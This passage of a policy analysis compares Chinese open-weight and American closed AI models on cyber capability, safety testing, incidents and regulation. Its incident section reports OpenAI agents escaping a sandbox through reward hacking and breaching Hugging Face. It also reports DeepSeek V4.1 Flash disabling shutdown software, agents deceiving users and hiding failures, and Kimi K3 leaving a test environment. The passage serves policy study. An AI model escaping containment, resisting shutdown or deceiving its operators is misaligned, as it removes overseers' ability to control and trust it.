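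For hacking, the lag appears to be shorter. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. On long simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. For the later GLM-5.3, CAISI put the lag at four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a longer lag for the same model.

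| Model | Estimate by | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Overall | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI, in The Straits Times | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

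The joint test of Kimi K3 helps show what such a lag means in practice. The institutes gave K3 a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. TechInformed points out that the later steps take more work and more specialist knowledge, so K3 was less than halfway to the goal at step 17.

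On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models did so on an average of 20. An attacker who had to switch from one of those models to K3 would therefore lose a lot of ability, which lowers the value for harm from switching in the break-even formula.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so hardly any attacker can use the versions tested, while anyone with enough computing power can run K3 exactly as the institutes did. A criminal may therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help. The comparison is a fair measure of capability, but it probably understates how much K3 adds to what criminals can do.

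K3's single success in ten attempts is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 different networks has an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least one. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation had a deliberate route to the goal, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

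Low prices make repeated attempts more practical. UK AISI estimated that one full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help only if failures are partly due to chance, and add little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

The gap can also close quickly. In April, Lohn thought China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. By September, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. Other tests show a larger difference. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

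Those months did have some value. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. These discoveries made the software safer only where its owners repaired the flaws in time, and the total doesn't include how many they repaired.

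### Whether other testers agree with CAISI

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win. When CAISI published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In its AI Action Plan, the government tells CAISI to study Chinese models in particular, so CAISI will publish more faults in them than in, say, French models, even if its tests are perfectly fair.

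Still, CAISI has published results that don't suit Lutnick's message. It found that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that public attacks could not hijack GLM-5.2. Researchers who only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably have left these results out.

The best independent check comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.3 about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. Japan is an American ally, but Z.ai had no reason to help Washington, and its own figure of about 8.70 lies between the two governments'.

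The Japanese test also shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model. On the first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, because in 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted its code for scoring. The institute then changed three settings for how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 then achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks, while K3, which became available about a month earlier, had achieved it on none. K3 may have been much weaker, but UK AISI and CAISI could run only a limited set of tests on it because of how they had to host it, whereas attackers can keep adjusting the set-up for as long as they like.

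Some errors can make a model look more capable than it is. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it remembered from training. Irregular has seen the same thing in closed models. The V8 flaws in ExploitBench are already public, so a high score doesn't show that a model can discover new ones.

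Cisco, Irregular and Anthropic broadly support CAISI's findings on refusals, although they tested different models. The hijacking results have less support because CAISI keeps its test private and outsiders can't rerun it.

### Openness and country of origin

Most of these tests compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of openness from that of the developer's choices. The 2025 evaluation is an exception because it included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Ticong reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of harmful requests made with public jailbreaks, while the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100 per cent. If the American range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can refuse almost as reliably as a closed one, at least until someone modifies it.

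Weak refusals seem to come from how a developer trains a model rather than from the decision to publish its weights. Someone determined to misuse a model can strip the safeguards from either gpt-oss or DeepSeek, so they will probably care more about which is more capable than about how often each one refuses. The original refusals matter much more for someone who types in a harmful request on impulse.

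Chinese models also differ widely from one another, as GLM-5.2's hijacking results show, and fine-tuning can add safeguards. Ticong notes that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. A developer's own claim of that kind isn't reliable evidence, but users who switch to a fine-tuned model may get one that is safer than the original.

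One evaluation of one Western open-weight model is weak evidence. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared it with Chinese open-weight models and closed American ones, but not with any Western open-weight models. Similar tests of current open-weight models from OpenAI, Mistral and Meta would show whether a European company that switches from Claude to a Mistral open-weight model loses as much protection as one that switches to Kimi.

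### Whether the alternatives are still less tested

The best-known Chinese models now only partly fit the description "less tested", which opponents of frontier duties often apply to the alternatives. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out, and published results for GLM-5.2 22 days after its release. The joint K3 results appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the weights were due.

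CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, as any university with enough computing power could have done. But CAISI tested the model without added filters, so someone who uses GLM-5.2 through a company with its own filters might get more refusals than CAISI did.

Chinese developers themselves publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and for only nine by the time of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The count goes back to 2021, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so we can't tell from the 3.6 per cent figure how much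 worse the Chinese record is.

A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. For example, CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, safeguards or hijacking. The companies may have tested privately, but customers can't tell whether they did.

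Government institutes fill only part of this gap. Their joint test of K3 covered only hacking. They also concentrate on the leading models, while people publish new fine-tuned versions far faster than any institute could evaluate them. An institute that finds a serious problem in an open-weight model can only warn people about it. The institutes found that K3's safeguards didn't prevent attacks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway.

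Chinese researchers have started to publish independent tests too. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time. This fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. The results include no comparison with American models, so the 39 per cent doesn't show that someone who left Claude for DeepSeek would get a less controllable agent.

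### What users gain by running a model themselves

The safest option for users' data may well be a Chinese model that they run themselves instead of using the developer's own service. UK AISI lists another benefit of open weights, which is that the developer can't change or withdraw the model once it is in use, and the June order showed why that matters.

An organisation that runs a model privately also takes on the developer's safety work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the organisation has to control who uses the model, keep logs, monitor it and enforce its own policies. A bank with a large security department may do this better than an AI company would, but a small firm that connects K3 to its email and doesn't monitor it is probably worse off than it was with Claude.

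Outsiders can study published weights in ways that a closed service doesn't allow, and UK AISI says some of its safety research depends on having them. This access helps with censorship, because researchers can measure it and users can try to train it away, as Perplexity did with R1. It helps less with a deliberately hidden flaw, because a flaw that appears only in response to a particular phrase could escape every test that doesn't include that phrase.

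### Closed models had the worst known accidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in that Hugging Face analysed with GLM-5.2. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes how they escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They got out through an internal tool with internet access, then entered Hugging Face's systems to complete their task. OpenAI saw the main cause as reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well on a task.

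Ding and Anderson write that Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents over the summer in which their models evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. The Indian Express reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

A developer that keeps its weights private can still fail to contain its own model. But a customer who switched from OpenAI to Z.ai would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing. If anything, the attack is a reason to place duties on the leading developers, since they build the most capable agents first.

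Nobody has reported a comparable attack by a Chinese model. The Straits Times reported that Reuters found at least 20 studies in which Chinese AI agents deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control. Colville found no such evidence in the developers' technical papers either. Those papers do describe agents using whatever network access they had to look for answers, and DeepSeek says one of its models tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

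Ding and Anderson, however, say that K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. The accounts may differ over what counts as an escape. Colville describes another test in which a misconfigured sandbox let K3 reach a list of websites, and K3 went straight to GitHub.

The cleaner Chinese record may also reflect less disclosure. China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law has no comprehensive requirement to tell the public either, but Hugging Face was free to announce the attack before OpenAI did. Colville thinks the public is less likely to learn of incidents this way in China. Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

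### Chinese developers have begun to hold back

Ding and Anderson report that by November 2026 some Chinese companies were making their newest models less useful to attackers. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These decisions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

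If this continues, people who switch to the newest Chinese models may find them good at ordinary work but poor at hacking, and the lag in cyber abilities could grow again. Li Xiaojian, who founded Fangcun, called removing offensive material from the training data a good but imperfect method. This method also doesn't change models that are already public. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

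## Whether the same rules can reach the alternatives

If a rule on leading developers sends users to models it doesn't cover, legislators could extend the rule to those models instead of dropping it. The proposals in Just Security and Tech Policy Press to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, take this approach. Some people will still switch, but the tests are meant to make the models they switch to safer.

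The break-even formula gives an idea of how much this could help. In the starting example, the rule backfired if more than 17 per cent of use moved to an alternative that caused 20 points of harm. If the same duty also cut that harm by a fifth, to 16 points, the break-even would rise to 25 per cent, and the alternative's existing users would be safer too. If the duty had that effect on only half of the alternative's use, its average harm would be 18 points and the break-even would be 20 per cent. A law that covers every model can still achieve little of this if nobody can enforce it.

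### Whom each law covers

None of the main laws exempts foreign companies. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, and the EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The laws also apply to open-weight models, with some exceptions in Europe. Alternatives fall outside the laws mainly because of the thresholds.

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Duties for those who modify a model |
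|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | A developer's own later training counts towards the 10^26 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same two tests as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
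| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Using more than a third of the original model's training compute |

Illinois's SB 315 has a revenue threshold as well.

DeepSeek's R1 falls below all these thresholds. Engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far below the cost threshold SB 1047 would have set.

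Newer Chinese models are larger, but they may still fall short of the American threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters would have to be trained on about 33 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations and 330 trillion to reach 10^26. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but that total isn't enough to determine its training compute, because a model of this type uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

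Lowering the threshold would cover V3 along with much weaker models. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland's public universities, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly twice as many as V3, though Apertus is less capable. A threshold based on capabilities would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test the model first, and the government may not get access to an open-weight model until its public release.

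The revenue tests create another gap. Moonshot's reported recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026 was below SB 53's threshold, while Alibaba and Tencent are far above it because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies. If Moonshot and Alibaba each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, both would have to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but only Alibaba would have to publish a safety framework. The revenue test protects small developers from high fixed costs, but some of them make the most popular alternatives.

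The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model (trained on the frontier model's outputs) if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable to build K3, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-source*. Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. A regulator would have had to settle that dispute to know whether the distillation test brought K3 under the law.

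The EU AI Act has the most flexible threshold. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, based on its abilities and how many people and businesses use it. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, so the developer of a sufficiently powerful Chinese open-weight model has the same testing and incident-reporting duties as the developer of a closed American one.

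Some Chinese developers may lose the exemption for smaller models as well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The Commission's guidelines don't count a licence with such restrictions as free and open-source.

### DeepSeek's app, a hosted copy and a fine-tuned copy

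How these laws apply to R1 depends partly on how people use it.

Someone who uses DeepSeek's app is dealing directly with the developer. The American laws put no duties on DeepSeek for R1, because the model is too small. In Europe, DeepSeek counts as a provider under the AI Act and has the lighter duties unless the Commission designates the model. Because R1 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply.

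A company can instead rent access to R1 on an American cloud, such as Microsoft's. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on whoever trained the model, so Microsoft has no duties under them for hosting R1. The Commission's guidelines similarly treat the developer who uploads a model to an online repository as its provider, rather than the repository. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, but not of customers who only wanted to run one.

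Suppose a small firm fine-tunes R1 on a thousand documents, or about a million tokens. By the same formula, this takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, and the firm would need roughly five million times as many to reach the EU's one-third test. It would also fall far below SB 1047's $10 million threshold and SB 53's revenue threshold. The same is true of someone who removes R1's safeguards and publishes the result.

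Other laws still apply to the small firm. If it uses its copy to screen job applicants in Germany, the EU's rules on high-risk uses will apply once they take effect, whether the model came from DeepSeek or OpenAI. A rule on uses therefore gives nobody a reason to switch models, but it doesn't stop criminals who ignore it.

### Enforcing a rule against a company in China

The Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. These are serious threats to OpenAI, which has European offices and paying customers. A Chinese developer with no European staff or assets could ignore a fine much more easily, at least until it wanted to sell something in Europe.

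No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, in August 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta also refused, so not signing doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba broke the law. But it does mean they haven't given the Commission the detailed commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have. It isn't clear whether any Chinese company received one of the information requests the Commission sent in August 2026.

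European data protection authorities have already acted against DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's authority asked the company what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app, and when it didn't, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

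South Korea got better results. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025, changed its privacy policy and returned to the app stores about two months later. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. So a Chinese developer will sometimes change its product to keep access to a market, even one where it has little physical presence.

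All these cases concerned DeepSeek's own service, and neither the Italian nor the Korean order affected people who had downloaded the weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Better privacy terms in the app would not have affected that attack.

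### Hosts, app stores and the companies that use the models

Governments can't recall published weights, but most people use open-weight models through a cloud host, an app or another company's product. Each of these is easier to regulate than a developer in Beijing.

Governments can probably exert the most control through cloud hosts. American companies such as Microsoft and Google sell access to Chinese open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data showing that 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. A government could require hosts above a certain size to filter dangerous requests and keep records, whichever model they run. Customers who switched to open models would then keep some of the protection that a closed developer provides.

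A stricter version could backfire by pushing people towards a riskier way of using Chinese models. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to an Axios report cited in The Week's *AI*. Hosts cannot honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so many would presumably stop offering Chinese models. Some of their customers would then switch to the developers' own services, which send user data to China.

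App stores can remove a chatbot from most phones in a country, though the website and the weights remain available.

Governments can also put duties on companies that deploy the models, such as keeping a list of the models they use. One group of recommendations in the House report has the heading "Know What Is Running". But developers can adapt and rename a model before they pass it on, so the company that deploys it may not know where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee compares this problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Huawei's equipment is easier to identify, though, because an inspector can see a radio on a tower.

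Some deployers already take precautions that the law doesn't require. Uren reports that DoorDash told the committees it treats all model output as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model files. These precautions protect DoorDash and its customers quite well against a hijacked or faulty model, but they aren't meant to stop a stranger from misusing the same weights.

### The American government's ban on DeepSeek

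Government purchasing rules are easier to enforce than most of these measures because the government can refuse to pay. US agencies began with their own bans. The Defense Information Systems Agency blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department and the Navy also prohibited it on government devices, and that New York, Tennessee and Virginia restricted its use by state employees.

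On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered all federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says that agencies could request an exception within 60 days and that DHS will review the order every year. Separate orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence apply to national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) says that these orders do not cover other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models.

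DHS published its order only on 20 October, and many contractors then had to act quickly. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that they must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in government work, and report any use they find within three business days.

The reasons DHS gave apply much more to DeepSeek's own service than to the weights. It pointed to servers in China, the personal data users provide when they open an account, and Chinese laws that give the government access to companies' records. None of this applies to a contractor running R1 on a server in Virginia. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which doesn't show that the weights are flawed. The broad order may still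 be sensible, since agencies can't easily check for hidden flaws and have other models to choose from, but DHS published little evidence for including the weights.

The order names only DeepSeek, so a contractor could switch to Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM and still comply. ExecutiveGov describes a September advisory in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency linked six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, to large-scale distillation of American models. Other purchasing rules cover a few more companies. The Pentagon memo *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) tells contracting officers to treat Alibaba, which makes Qwen, as a Chinese military company for most purposes, with a limited exception while a court considers a challenge.

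Bills in Congress would close more of the gap. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October. The Act would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill lists ten Chinese developers and covers models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression.

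This definition is much broader than the EU's one-third test. The small firm with the million-token fine-tune would have no developer duties under the AI Act but could not sell its model to the Pentagon. Someone would have to decide what "substantially" means. Distillation will be particularly hard to judge, because an American model trained partly on text generated by Qwen contains none of Qwen's weights, and its developer may not know where all the text came from.

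There is little public evidence of what the federal bans have achieved. They have presumably removed DeepSeek from some government computers, but they have had no obvious effect on its wider popularity, which they were not meant to reduce. A month after DHS published its order, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter.

### The dispute over a wider ban

After Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, American companies began to fear that the government would restrict Chinese open-weight models for everyone. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group with about 200 member companies, wrote to President Trump and his officials to oppose such restrictions. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports that the group wanted "targeted safeguards" and continued access to the models. It argued that banning downloads would not stop the models from spreading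 and could hold back the next generation of American startups. Suhail Doshi, a member who runs the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "shut down immediately".

Larger companies, including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta, published their own letter two days later. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that they warned officials not to drive more users to Chinese systems. They were making the substitution argument about limits on open-weight models, not about duties on the leading developers.

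The companies' interests make their positions hard to interpret. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models. OpenAI later signed the letter, but *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models, which have been forcing down the two companies' prices. Doshi said a ban would be "great for Anthropic" because startups would have to buy its models instead.

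If Doshi is right about that, a ban would move users to more closely monitored models. Anyone who opposes frontier duties because they push people towards Chinese models should count this as a benefit of the ban, even if it costs the startups a lot of money. His prediction about closures is harder to accept, since nearly all the American companies that pay for platforms like OpenRouter also pay OpenAI or Anthropic. But a startup that has trained its product on Kimi's weights can't simply switch to Claude, and the House Homeland Security Committee accepts that replacing an embedded model can take months.

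The association's claim about the spread of the models is right in one sense, because an American ban would not remove copies in Brazil or Germany, or on the computers of people who ignore the law. Whether this defeats the case for a ban depends on the ban's purpose. The government could protect American companies from a hidden flaw, or from depending on a supplier that Beijing can influence, just by getting those companies to stop using the models. To prevent cyberattacks, it would need to keep the weights from attackers, which an American ban can't do.

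The House report, published on 20 November, warns of both misuse and hidden dangers to American users. It says anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Its case on hidden dangers is weaker. It warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, but Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" because the same could be true of any AI system. He thinks the bigger risk is that American laboratories can't compete.

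According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the two committees wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but did not ask for a general ban. They also wanted the government to support American open-weight models, which Uren considers their best idea. This would give companies that need weights another place to get them, which directly addresses the supply-side version of the substitution argument. One candidate is Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI released in October. Zhou reports that it has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, so it would need about 72 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold. An American alternative like Beam might therefore have no more frontier duties than the Chinese model it replaces.

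Even without a ban, political pressure may be changing what some companies do. Cursor, a coding company that built its own model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor also had a commercial reason to change, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops Grok.

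By early December, the government had not banned Chinese open-weight models from ordinary commercial use. Politico's sources had said in July that senior officials weren't seriously considering an outright ban, and *The New York Times* reported that the White House preferred to ban specific models. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on that list, but Americans kept using its GLM models because a listing restricts exports to the company, not the use of its models. The sanctions that Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned in July could have a much wider effect.

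Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill, and that they expected to release its text within days. It was not yet clear whether the text would include section 1651.

### Limits on computing power

The US government has gone further in restricting the chips that Chinese developers use for training. It already limited exports to China, but developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some of these rentals. Operators that already offer such rentals may need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

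This could weaken future alternatives whether or not their developers cooperate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The person thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had gotten better at preventing distillation, and the rule could delay it further.

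The delays may not last. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether those chips can support long training runs. Z.ai also says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

Commerce also has an older rule that applies more directly to foreign models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models, including models that foreign companies trained on American chips. According to Mondaq, the government stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but never removed it from the regulations, so the government could revive the controls without much notice. The controls don't apply to published weights, however, so a Chinese developer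 could avoid them by publishing its model's weights, which could not then be withdrawn.
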